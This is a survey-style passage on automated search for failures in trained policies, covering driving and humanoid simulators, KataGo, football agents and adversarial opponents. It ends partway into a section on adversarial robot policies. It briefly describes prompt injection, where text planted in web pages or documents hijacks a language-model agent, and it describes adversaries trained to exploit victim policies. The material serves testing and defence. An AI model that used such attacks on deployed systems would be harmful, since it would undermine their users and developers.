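# Automated search for failures in trained AI policies, and how flaws become exploits and get patched

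## What are failures, flaws and exploits in a trained policy?

Automated failure search uses a program to look for situations where a trained machine-learning system behaves badly. Researchers have applied it to game-playing programs, simulated robots and vehicles, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In each case, they test a policy, which is the rule the system uses to choose its next action, learned from data or practice instead of written by a programmer. A policy can do very well on average and still go badly wrong in situations that ordinary tests never reach. Once someone has found such a situation, it matters whether other people can cause it on purpose, and whether the developer can repair the policy to prevent them from doing so.

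### Three policies

The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines a policy as a function that takes in what the agent has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each action it might take next. This definition is broad enough to cover very different systems.

KataGo plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) studied it. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo then searches ahead from the most promising moves, and the number of positions it examines before each move is its number of visits. KataGo with no search and KataGo with ten million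 visits use the same network, but strictly speaking they are different policies, and the second is far stronger.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a policy to drive a simulated racing car. At each step, the policy receives 15 numbers describing the car's position, its speed and the nearby track. Another 12 numbers set the shape of the track, which is the starting situation for an episode (one run from start to finish).

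A language model agent carries out tasks by producing text, some of which triggers tools such as a web browser. It is less clear what the policy includes for such an agent. The survey just mentioned equates the policy with the model's parameters, whereas *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also includes the scaffold, the code that writes prompts, routes tool calls and manages memory. The broader definition is more useful for repairs, because a developer can change what the agent does without changing the model.

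### From one crash to a patch

A failure is a single episode in which the policy does something its developers count as unacceptable, such as the car hitting a wall. The developers have to choose the criterion themselves. Uesato and colleagues counted any collision with a wall, and for a simulated humanoid whose task was to stand, they counted any episode in which its head dropped below 0.7 metres. Failure is harder to define in Go, because losing to a better player is not a defect. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an opponent that beat their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself. The opponent won by reaching final boards that human players would have scored as wins for AlphaZero, because humans remove dead stones before counting and most computer Go environments do not. Whether AlphaZero failed in those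 games depends on which rules its developers had in mind.

One crash may also be bad luck. Uesato and colleagues separate the track shape, x, which the tester controls, from the remaining randomness in the car and the simulator, which the tester neither controls nor sees. They write f(x) for the probability that the car crashes on track x. If f(x) is one in a thousand, the tester learns little about that track from a crash there. But if the car crashes almost every time on a certain hairpin, and on other hairpins like it, the policy has a flaw, meaning a persistent weakness that produces a whole class of failures. The hairpin only brings out a weakness in how the policy has learned to handle such bends.

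A person who can create the hairpin, say by setting out cones on a test road, has an exploit, which is a repeatable procedure for triggering a flaw on purpose, for gain or harm. The flaw was already there and could have caused crashes without that person. One definition of "vulnerability" in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, covers both cases by describing a weakness that someone may exploit intentionally or trigger by accident.

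A patch is any change to the policy, or to the system around it, that is meant to stop an exploit or remove a flaw. A rule that slows the car down near cones would stop this exploit without making the policy any better at hairpins, whereas further training on hairpins would target the flaw itself. Uesato and colleagues did something similar before testing by training the car on sharper turns than it would later meet, which cut its failure probability roughly 20-fold.

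Other fields define these terms more broadly. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. ("Policy" here means a rule that people have set, not a learned policy.) *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same wording for AI flaws of every kind, including safety problems that involve no malice. It reserves "incident" for real-world events that have already led to harm, loss or a breach of the rules, so a crash in a simulator is a failure but not an incident.

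### Why a good average does not bound the worst case

Developers usually judge a policy by its average score over situations drawn at random, so rare failures barely lower the score. A car that always finishes on 999 of 1,000 equally likely tracks and always crashes on the other has an average success rate of 99.9%, but its worst-case success rate is zero. Anyone who can choose the track can make it crash every time. Raising the average to 99.9999% would not rule out the existence of such a track.

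Improving a policy's average performance does not seem to reliably remove its worst failures. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 snapshots of the humanoid policy, spaced evenly through its training, and found that the failure probability did not fall steadily, although average reward in this kind of training usually rises more or less steadily. They attribute this to the rarity of failures during training, which leaves the learning process almost nothing to correct. Wang and colleagues chose to study KataGo partly because all its training games are against an opponent that is trying to win, which ought to help remove its worst failures. Their adversary still won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

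Rare failures can dominate even a policy's average performance if they are harmful enough. Uesato and colleagues imagine a self-driving car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. A car that crashes more than once per 100 million miles would be worse than no car, and the company would have to drive at least that far in random testing to find out whether its car does.

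### What an attacker can do

How much a flaw matters depends on who can trigger it. In the driving example, the attacker chooses the starting situation but doesn't intervene while the policy runs. Uesato and colleagues allow only tracks that the track generator could produce, so an impossible track can't explain a crash.

In Go, the adversary (the policy trained to make another one fail) shares an environment with the victim (the policy under attack). The adversary can place stones or pass like any other player, and the victim replies. Lan and colleagues instead added two chosen moves to the board, which got KataGo to play badly when it used little search. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can dictate moves has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign. Their objection applies well beyond Go, because a successful attack is less informative when it assumes powers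 that a real attacker is unlikely to have.

An attacker can target a language model by typing input directly as a user, or by planting text in a web page or document that an agent will later read. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) attributes many of these weaknesses to the design choice of giving the model data and instructions through the same channel, which allows text that should be data to work as a command.

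Attackers also differ in what they know. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including its weights. Black-box access means little or no knowledge, with at most the ability to send queries through the normal interface. Gray-box access lies between them, and its definition varies. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. Wang and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can run the victim on any input and see the outputs, but not the weights. This second meaning suits trained policies better, and anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this kind of access. NIST would probably classify plain queries as black-box access, but KataGo's network returns a probability for every move, which is much more than a chatbot's user sees.

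Finally, the victim's policy may stay the same or keep changing. Wang and colleagues assume it stays the same, as when a developer releases a model and leaves its weights alone. The attacker can then practise against a copy for as long as the budget lasts, and whatever works on the copy will work on the original. If the developer updates the system every few weeks, an attack that worked on an old copy may not work on the current version. An unchanging victim also simplifies the mathematics. Timbers and colleagues point out that a game against an opponent whose policy never changes is a single-player problem, with the opponent as part of the environment, so the attacker can use standard reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to look for a way to win.

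### Exploitability

In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, game theory has an exact measure of how badly a policy can do. It needs two ingredients. The value of the game is the expected payoff when both sides play optimally; *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, credits John von Neumann with the first proof, in 1928, that such optimal play exists. The best response to a policy is the opponent that gains the most against it. Then:

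exploitability = (best response's expected payoff against the policy) − (value of the game)

When the two seats differ, as White and Black do in chess, researchers usually calculate this for each seat and take the mean.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0. An example policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

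| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Expected payoff to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Paper | 1/2 | 1/4 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 1/4 | 1/2 | −0.25 |

An opponent who mixes the three gets a weighted average of these payoffs, so they can't do better than always playing paper. The policy loses 0.25 points per game on average to an opponent who always plays paper, so its exploitability is 0.25. A policy that plays each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

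Ordinary match results can hide how exploitable a policy is. Timbers and colleagues note that a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability only breaks even against one who always plays rock, although always playing rock is about as exploitable as a policy can be. They found a similar effect in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game used in research, where a near-optimal player beat a badly flawed trained agent but won only about 30% of what a best response would have won.

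Nobody can compute the best response in large games. Go has roughly 10^172 possible states, and the calculation would have to work through the whole tree of possible games. Researchers instead train an adversary, whose result gives a lower bound on exploitability because the best response is by definition at least as good as any particular opponent. If a win at Go scores +1 and a loss scores −1, and the players swap colours so that the game's value is 0, then an adversary that wins 97% of its games shows an exploitability of at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

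Timbers and colleagues checked how loose the bound is in games where the exact value can be computed. Their learned opponent recovered 93% of that value against the trained agent in Leduc poker, but only 69% in a larger poker game against a player who simply calls every bet. The chess result is more worrying. Their opponent learned to beat an early snapshot of AlphaZero but never beat later ones. The researchers suspect that it never won a first game against them and so had nothing to learn from. That would be a failure of the search, so the result doesn't prove that the later snapshots were sound.

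The measure also fails to separate policies at the top of its range. A strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how much training an adversary needs, and Wang and colleagues track computing time alongside win rate.

That brings the idea closer to what security engineers mean by exploitability. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, a standard for rating software vulnerabilities, uses the term for how easily, and by what technical means, a weakness can be used. An opponent can win only a quarter of a point per game from the rock-heavy policy, but anyone who notices the bias can do it. KataGo loses nearly every game to an opponent who uses its weakness, but finding that weakness took a dedicated training run. Only the security sense applies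 directly to cars and language models, because they usually aren't playing a zero-sum game with an agreed value. For them, the closest equivalent of game-theoretic exploitability is the probability of failure in the worst situation an attacker can create.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Rock-paper-scissors is also the standard example of non-transitivity. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so the players can be ranked from best to worst. In a non-transitive game, they can't be ranked this way because C may beat A.

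This matters for any policy that learns by playing itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play assumes a new version that beats the current one will also beat all the earlier ones. When strategies beat each other in a cycle, a policy can keep beating its latest version without becoming any harder to beat in general.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that Go contains a cycle at least 2^1000 strategies long. The proof relies on players being able to signal to each other through early moves while either side can still win, so that strategies can settle the result according to which opponent they face. Sensible players don't play this way, and the paper's broader hypothesis is that cycles become rarer as skill rises, which would give a game the shape of a spinning top with a narrow tip. *Measuring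 the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), which counts three-way cycles as one of its measures, found the same shape in records of human games.

KataGo is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. It beats human professionals but loses to an adversary that most amateurs can beat. In the simplified model that Czarnecki and colleagues use for their theorems, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so a cycle must lie within a single layer, and KataGo would have to share its layer with an ordinary amateur. Records of human games include nobody who trained solely to beat KataGo, so one can still defend the hypothesis as a claim about how strong players actually play, but an attacker has no reason to play that way.

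Wang and colleagues use the cycle to distinguish an attack from better play. An adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo, whereas one that also beat every amateur might simply be a better Go player, and they would hesitate to call that an attack. They also expect the remaining weaknesses to be hard to find, because self-play tends to find the easy ones and train them away.

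## How does a search over situations find rare failures?

### The cost of random testing

The simplest way to look for failures is to run the policy from randomly chosen starting situations and count how often it fails. If the policy fails with probability p per episode, the first failure takes 1/p episodes on average, but individual searches can vary a lot. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a policy to brake a simulated car in front of an obstacle and ran ten random searches for a failure. One took 518 episodes and another 131,188.

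Showing that failures are rare takes even longer. The probability of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a tester who sees no failure in n episodes can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. The self-driving car company from the previous section, which can accept at most one crash per 100 million miles, would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash to be this confident.

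Simulators reduce the resources each episode takes, but often not enough for random testing to find rare failures. The simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues trained to stand falls about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls. After 300,000 episodes, slightly more than the policy was trained on, the chance would still be 6.5%.

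Random testing is slow because most of its episodes start in situations that the policy handles well. Suppose that 1% of starts are hard, that the policy fails in 1% of episodes from a hard start, and that it never fails from the others. Its overall failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so random testing needs about 10,000 episodes to find one failure. A tester who knows which starts are hard can run only those, and needs about 100 episodes.

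No search can average fewer than 100 episodes here, because the outcome from a hard start still depends on chance. In general, the fastest possible search repeatedly runs the policy from the start x with the highest failure probability f(x), which takes 1/f(x) episodes on average.

### Learning where to look

Nobody knows f(x) in advance, so Uesato and colleagues estimate it with a failure predictor, a small neural network that takes a start and returns the probability that the policy will fail from it. Evaluating the network takes almost no compute compared with running an episode, so a tester can screen thousands of starts and run only the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.

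The predictor needs examples of failures to learn from, and a good policy provides hardly any. The final humanoid policy would fail only about three times in 300,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore use failures from earlier, weaker versions of the same policy. Training produces these versions anyway, so the developers only need to record each episode's start and outcome. Uesato and colleagues discard the beginning of training, when the policy fails almost everywhere, and keep the last 150,000 episodes for the racing car and the last 200,000 for the humanoid. For each outcome, the predictor also receives how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training process was adding to the policy's actions.

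A simplified model shows why this can work. Suppose that the failure probability splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g(x) is the difficulty of the start and h(θ) is the weakness of version θ of the policy. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many examples of failure to learn g from. The predictor may still get h badly wrong for the final version, but that error doesn't affect the search, because it multiplies every prediction by the same number and leaves the ranking of the starts unchanged.

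The search then repeats four steps until it finds a failure:

1. Draw n starts at random from the usual generator (1,000 for the car and 10,000 for the humanoid).
2. Score each start with the predictor.
3. Run the policy from the start with the highest score.
4. If the policy succeeds, go back to the first step with a new batch.

Drawing a fresh batch of starts each time keeps the search from getting stuck on a single start whose score is badly wrong. The predictor is only an approximation, so the start with the highest score anywhere may be one of these mistakes. Larger batches still helped in these experiments. With batches a tenth of the size, the median search took 23 episodes instead of 5 for the car, and 173 instead of 33 for the humanoid.

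The table shows the median expected number of episodes to a first failure across five separately trained policies, with the range in brackets.

| | Random testing | Guided search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198-fold |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100-fold |

The saving in time is smaller because training the predictor also takes time. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall, whereas the guided search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, which makes it about 61 times faster.

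This method assumes that weaker versions of the policy fail in ways related to how the final one fails. If training has removed the old failures and left different ones, the predictor will direct the search to the wrong starts. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying every start that had caused a failure during training. On the humanoid, this needed a median of 10,000 episodes, while random testing needed 11 times as many. But for one of the five policies, none of the old starts still caused a failure, and the search had to fall back on random testing. A predictor has an advantage here because it can pick out new starts that resemble the old failures.

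Vardhan and Sztipanovits tested the assumption independently on their braking policies. Guided search again needed far fewer episodes than random testing, averaging 6 instead of 10,738 in a simple version of the task, and 36 instead of 22,252 when the road had a patch with different friction. But they found that the predictor's quality varied a lot with how the policy's training had gone. They attributed this to policies not improving steadily during training, which can make earlier failures a poor guide to later ones. So although the savings in the table are real, a developer can't count on them for a new policy.

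An alternative is to fit a probability distribution to starting situations known to cause failures and draw new tests from it. The tester can update this distribution after each new failure and add cases from experts or accident statistics. A predictor trained only on the policy's own history would not be trained on these cases. In ten searches on the harder task, the distribution method needed an average of 6 episodes to find each failure, compared with 24 for the predictor. Ten searches are too few to settle which method is better.

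### Estimating how often the policy fails

A guided search targets situations where the policy seems likely to fail, so its results don't show how often the policy would fail in normal use. A humanoid that falls once in 33 selected episodes might fall once in a thousand ordinary episodes or once in a million.

Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws starts from a distribution q that favours the hard ones, then weights each failure by w(x) = p_X(x)/q(x), where p_X(x) is the normal probability of its start x. A failure from a start that the tester draws 50 times as often as usual therefore counts as 1/50 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights over all the failures, divided by the number of episodes.

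This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as q gives some chance to every start from which the policy can fail. The choice of q otherwise affects only how much the estimate varies between repetitions. Uesato and colleagues prove that it varies least when q(x) is proportional to p_X(x) × √f(x).

Sampling each start in proportion to its failure probability, without the square root, doesn't work well, as a variant of the earlier example shows. As before, 1% of starts are hard and fail 1% of the time, but the other 99% now fail once in a million episodes.

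| Starts sampled in proportion to | Share of episodes on hard starts | Episodes per failure | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal frequency | 1% | 9,900 | 1 |
| Normal frequency × f | 99% | 101 | 1 |
| Normal frequency × √f | 50% | 199 | 1/26 |

Sampling in proportion to f finds failures fastest, but its estimate is exactly as noisy as random testing's. It rarely samples the easy starts, so a failure found there must be given a weight of 101. Sampling in proportion to the square root of f gives half of the episodes to the easy starts, where a failure has a weight of about 2. Finding each failure takes twice as long, but an equally accurate estimate needs 26 times fewer episodes.

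The true failure probability f is unknown, so the tester uses the predictor's estimate. They draw a start at random, keep it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, and otherwise draw again. Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three in 95% of attempts. It took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate is much harder than finding one failure, which took only 33 episodes for the humanoid, because the estimate depends on every kind of failure and not only the easiest to find.

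Researchers can use such estimates to choose between versions of a policy. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 snapshots of their humanoid policy, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. With the guided estimates, they could pick a version that was more than three times as reliable.

### Newer predictors: INDAGO and DreamTest

Picking the worst start from a random batch is a crude form of search, because it doesn't use the results of earlier batches to choose the next one. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) introduced INDAGO, a tool that also trains a failure predictor on the training record, but then changes a start little by little to raise the predicted probability of failure. In a parking task, for example, it can calculate that turning the car to face away from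 its parking space would raise the prediction most, and make that change first. One version of the tool keeps improving a single start (hill climbing). Another keeps a population of starts, combines pairs of them and retains the best (a genetic algorithm). Both can begin from starts that caused failures during training.

The researchers tested it on three simulated tasks: parking a car, making a humanoid walk, and driving around a track. Each method generated 100 starting situations per run, and the table shows how many caused a failure, averaged over ten runs and rounded to whole numbers.

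| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst of a random batch | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing because it finds more varied failures than the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm finds more failures in total, but it tends to produce many versions of the same one.

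On the humanoid, random testing and the worst-of-a-batch method have the same rounded average. Biagiola and Tonella found a statistically significant advantage for picking the worst of a batch, but it was far smaller than the 3,100-fold saving that Uesato and colleagues had measured on their humanoid. The two humanoid tasks differ, and INDAGO's predictor had less data to learn from because its humanoid's training record contained only 270 usable failures. In the humanoid and driving tasks, INDAGO's evaluation also counted a start as a failure only if the policy failed from it in more than half of ten repeats. This rule excludes starts like those in the toy example, from which the policy fails 1% of the time. A search by Uesato and colleagues would count such a start the first time the policy failed from it.

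INDAGO's predictors weren't very accurate. In the driving task, only 25% of the starts that the predictor labelled as failures had led to one, and it missed 88% of the real failures. It was still useful because a search only needs an estimate of which changes make failure more likely, not a correct label for every start.

A search for harder versions of a task may produce an impossible one, and failing an impossible task isn't evidence of a weakness in the policy. To check for this, Biagiola and Tonella continued training the policies on the failures the searches had found, and the policies learned to handle all of them. This is good evidence that the failures came from weaknesses in the policies.

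When a policy's training record contains very few failures, INDAGO can replace the pass-or-fail label with a measure of how close each episode came to failing, such as the car's greatest distance from the centre of the track. Near misses then provide information too. For a driving policy with only 13 recorded failures, this raised the number of failures found from 3 to 10.

*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) uses more of the training record than the predictors described so far, which estimate the probability of failure directly from the start and ignore what happens in between. Training also produces a step-by-step log of what the policy observed and did, and DreamTest uses this log to train a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation will change from one step to the next.

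Given a new start, the world model predicts the policy's first action, then the situation that follows, then the next action, until the imagined episode is almost certainly over. At each step it also estimates the probability that the episode ends there, and the probability that such an ending would be a failure. DreamTest multiplies these two probabilities and adds up the products over all steps. If an imagined drive has a 20% chance of ending at a sharp bend, where 90% of endings are crashes, and an 80% chance of ending in the finish area, where 10% are crashes, its score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. DreamTest averages the scores of several imagined episodes to get the final score for a start. This requires neither the simulator nor the policy, and ranking 3,000 starts takes about 30 seconds.

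Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 simulator runs on the same kinds of task that INDAGO had used, and counted the new failures it found. In the parking task, DreamTest found 14.5 on average, 29% more than the 11.2 found by the best competing method. Random testing found 0.5. DreamTest also found 21.5 against 17.6 in the humanoid task (22% more) and 12.2 against 6.8 in the driving task (79% more). The humanoid difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the other two are statistically significant.

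These gains compare the best version of DreamTest on each task with the best version of its competitors, and the best version wasn't always the same. DreamTest did best with hill climbing in the parking task, but in the driving task, hill climbing found only 4.7 new failures with DreamTest and 4.6 with an INDAGO-style predictor. Somebody testing a new policy wouldn't know beforehand which search to use, so they would probably see a smaller gain. The winning versions also averaged the scores of ten world models, each taking between 20 minutes and an hour to train.

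Imagining the episode seems to help most when the outcome depends on what happens during it. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained network but skipped the imagined episodes, a standard measure of how well the network ranked failures above successes fell by more than half in the driving task. The measure hardly changed for the humanoid, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the humanoid will fall.

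### Stale labels and old failures

Xu and colleagues also identified two problems that affect earlier results in this field. One is that labels in a training record become outdated as the policy changes. A start that caused a failure halfway through training may not cause one for the final policy, yet earlier evaluations of these predictors treated the recorded outcomes as the truth. When Xu and colleagues reran the recorded starts with the final policies, the outcome changed for 2% of them in the parking task, 8% in the humanoid task and 10% in the driving task.

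These percentages are small only because most recorded episodes succeeded and did so again under the final policy. The reported figures imply that roughly 60% of the recorded failures in the parking and humanoid tasks, and almost 40% in the driving task, no longer failed under that policy. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each start was run only once with the final policy. Even so, a predictor that scores well on the old labels may largely be predicting the failures of earlier versions of the policy.

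The other problem is that a search that begins from known failures may find the same ones again. In one of the driving experiments, a genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest found an average of 36.8 failures per run, and 33 of them were exact copies of failures in the training record. This casts doubt on INDAGO's best result, the 42 failures in the driving task, because that search also began from recorded failures and the count didn't exclude copies. Biagiola and Tonella had noticed a related problem in their parking task, where replaying the recorded failures without any search caused 31 failures, more than either version of INDAGO found.

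Known failures are worth replaying because testing them takes little computation and a developer needs to know which ones remain. But replaying them reveals nothing new about the policy, so replayed and new failures should be counted separately. Xu and colleagues count a failure as new unless every number describing its start matches a recorded failure after rounding to four decimal places. In the parking task, a tiny shift in the starting position of the car that the policy controls could make a failure count as new. So they also group failures by how the policy behaved, such as by the path the car took. DreamTest usually covered more of these groups than its competitors, but in the driving task the genetic algorithm covered hardly more than one group per run.

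### Searching for variety

Fifty versions of the same crash reveal only one flaw to a developer. Quality-diversity search tries to avoid this repetition by looking for many different kinds of failure, and for the worst failure of each kind. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) used it in a method called MADRID to study TiZero, a policy that plays simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero had trained for 45 days and beaten earlier methods by a large margin.

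MADRID keeps an archive of game situations, each specifying the positions of the ball and the players. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position, and each cell holds only the situation found so far that is worst for TiZero. The search picks a situation from the archive, moves the ball and the players slightly at random, and tests the result. The new situation replaces the one already in its cell if it is worse for TiZero. A terrible situation near one goal therefore can't replace a moderately bad one in midfield, so the search looks for weaknesses all over the pitch.

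It is less obvious how to decide which situations are bad. Conceding a goal isn't enough, because a team that starts with an opposing striker in front of an empty net will concede whatever it does. MADRID uses regret instead, which measures how much better another policy would have done in the same situation:

regret(θ) = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

Here θ is the situation, and V(A, B) is A's average result when it plays against B from that situation. The result is +1 if A scores first, −1 if B does and 0 if neither scores within 128 steps. The regret is 1 if the reference policy scores from a position where neither side scores when TiZero plays a copy of itself. The highest possible regret is 2, when the reference policy scores from a position where TiZero concedes to its copy.

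The ideal reference would be a perfect player, but nobody has one, so MADRID uses 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in programs, and keeps a separate set of cells for each. Most of these policies are weaker than TiZero overall, but each is useful as long as it does better in some situations, because TiZero has clearly made a mistake in those situations. Low regret doesn't show that TiZero played well, since all 51 reference policies may have played badly from that position too.

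TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies when play started from random positions, but a nominally weaker policy did better in about 90% of the situations that MADRID found. Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst cases and found several weaknesses. TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and it sometimes shot into its own goal without any pressure from opponents. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker who moved slowly with the ball could walk past three of them and score. These findings are much more useful to a developer than a list of lost games because each one identifies a specific behavior to repair.

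The 90% figure needs some caution because the outcome of a football situation depends partly on luck, and MADRID estimates regret from only four repeats. The archive keeps the highest estimate in each cell, so some situations may be there because TiZero was unlucky. The search also places the players directly, so some situations may never come up in a real match. This second problem matters less for the offside passes and the slow attackers, since both could happen in many ordinary positions.

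The same kind of search works on text. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) also applies it to prompts for language models, which a later section covers.

### Steering an episode after it has started

The methods so far choose how an episode starts and leave the rest to chance. Adaptive stress testing also chooses the disturbances that the system faces at each step, such as an error in a sensor reading or a pedestrian's change of speed. This works only in a simulator, where the tester can control events that would be random in the real world. Engineers developed the method for aircraft systems that help pilots avoid mid-air collisions, and later applied it to simulated self-driving cars.

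With this much control, a search can nearly always cause a crash, for example by making a pedestrian run into the side of a stationary car. Such crashes aren't very informative, so the search looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. In practice, it maximizes the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities. Suppose one crash requires a single gust of wind with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another requires ten sensor errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The sums are about −6.9 and −23, so the search ranks the crash caused by the gust higher.

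The answer is accurate only if the assumed probabilities are. The calculation above treats the ten sensor errors as independent, but a single loose cable could cause all ten, in which case that crash may be the more likely of the two. The probability of the most likely route to a failure also doesn't give the overall failure rate, because thousands of less likely routes may add up to more. Importance sampling is better for estimating that rate, whereas adaptive stress testing shows the developer a plausible way for a failure to happen.

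The search can be a policy trained by reinforcement learning, much like the opponents in the next section. The main difference is that an opponent can make any legal move and has no incentive to choose a probable one.

### What a search can miss

All the experiments in this section took place in simulators, and no simulator is perfectly accurate. This is a bigger problem for a guided search than for random testing, because a search for failures will also find the simulator's errors. If the simulator gets tyre grip wrong on a certain kind of bend and the car crashes as a result, the search will keep going back to bends like that. The AlphaZero opponent in the previous section similarly won by exploiting the way its environment counted dead stones. The search can also miss real failures, for instance if the simulator's cameras never get dirty.

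Errors in a world model are less serious, because DreamTest runs every proposed start in the simulator before it counts a failure. In the driving task, the world model sometimes predicted that the car would keep driving past the point where it crashed in the simulator. Such errors can waste test runs or cause DreamTest to overlook a failure, but they can't make it count a false one. The simulator's results need a similar check against reality. Guided search makes this more practical, since a laboratory could run a real robot from 33 selected starts but not from 110,000 random ones. It would still check only the failures that the simulator could show.

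A search also can't find failures outside the space its designers chose. The racing car's starts differ only in the shape of the track, so the search can't show what the car does in rain or when another car brakes in front of it. INDAGO's humanoid always begins close to one standard pose, with every value within 0.03 of that pose. A wider space would contain more failures, but it would also contain impossible situations, and somebody would have to decide how common each situation is for the failure rate to be meaningful. Predictors may also be less reliable in a wider space. When Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on parking spaces that had never been the target during training, it ranked the failures only slightly better than the best older predictor, and the difference could have been due to chance.

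If a tester runs 1,000 random episodes without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the tester instead runs 1,000 episodes from the starts that a predictor ranked as most dangerous, and none fail, the same bound applies only to starts chosen that way. The policy should be safer from other starts if the ranking is right, but these episodes don't test the ranking.

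Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem. Its estimates are unbiased, so they are correct on average over many tests, but a developer normally runs only one. In the earlier example, the policy fails about once in 10,000 episodes. Suppose a third kind of start makes up 1 in 10,000 of all starts and always leads to a failure, but the predictor mistakes it for an easy one. The true failure rate is now about 1 in 5,000. Square-root sampling would pick this kind of start only about once in 20,000 episodes, so 95% of tests with 1,000 episodes would miss it and typically put the failure rate at about half its true value. The other 5% would include it and give an estimate around ten times too high.

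Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk and give two reasons why it may be smaller in practice. A predictor trained on weaker versions of a policy usually overestimates the danger, and they designed the humanoid's predictor to give higher failure probabilities to starts unlike any in its training data. They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, and using the estimate from the random tests if those turn up several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes needed. It also gives a bound that holds even if the predictor is wrong. A tester who spends half of a 10,000-episode budget on random starts and sees no failures there can say with 95% confidence that the policy fails in at most about 6 of every 10,000 episodes.

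## How is an opponent trained to find a policy's weaknesses?

A tester can make a policy fail by choosing its starting situation. If the policy shares its environment with other players, another player's behaviour during the episode can also make it fail. To search for such behaviour, the tester freezes the policy, called the victim, and trains an adversary over many games against it, rewarding the adversary whenever the victim loses. The tester doesn't need to know the victim's weaknesses in advance, because the adversary learns from the rewards.

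### A robot that wins by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries of this kind against simulated robots. Most earlier attacks on learned policies had altered the victim's input directly, for example by adding faint noise to a camera image. An ordinary opponent can change that input only through its own actions, as a pedestrian changes what a self-driving car's camera records by moving around in front of it. Gleave and colleagues wanted to know whether an adversary limited in this way could still confuse its victim.

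Another research group had trained the victims by self-play, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The other games were a penalty shoot-out and sumo wrestling, in which a robot wins by staying up after its opponent has fallen. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of its victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each episode and had no access to the victim's weights.

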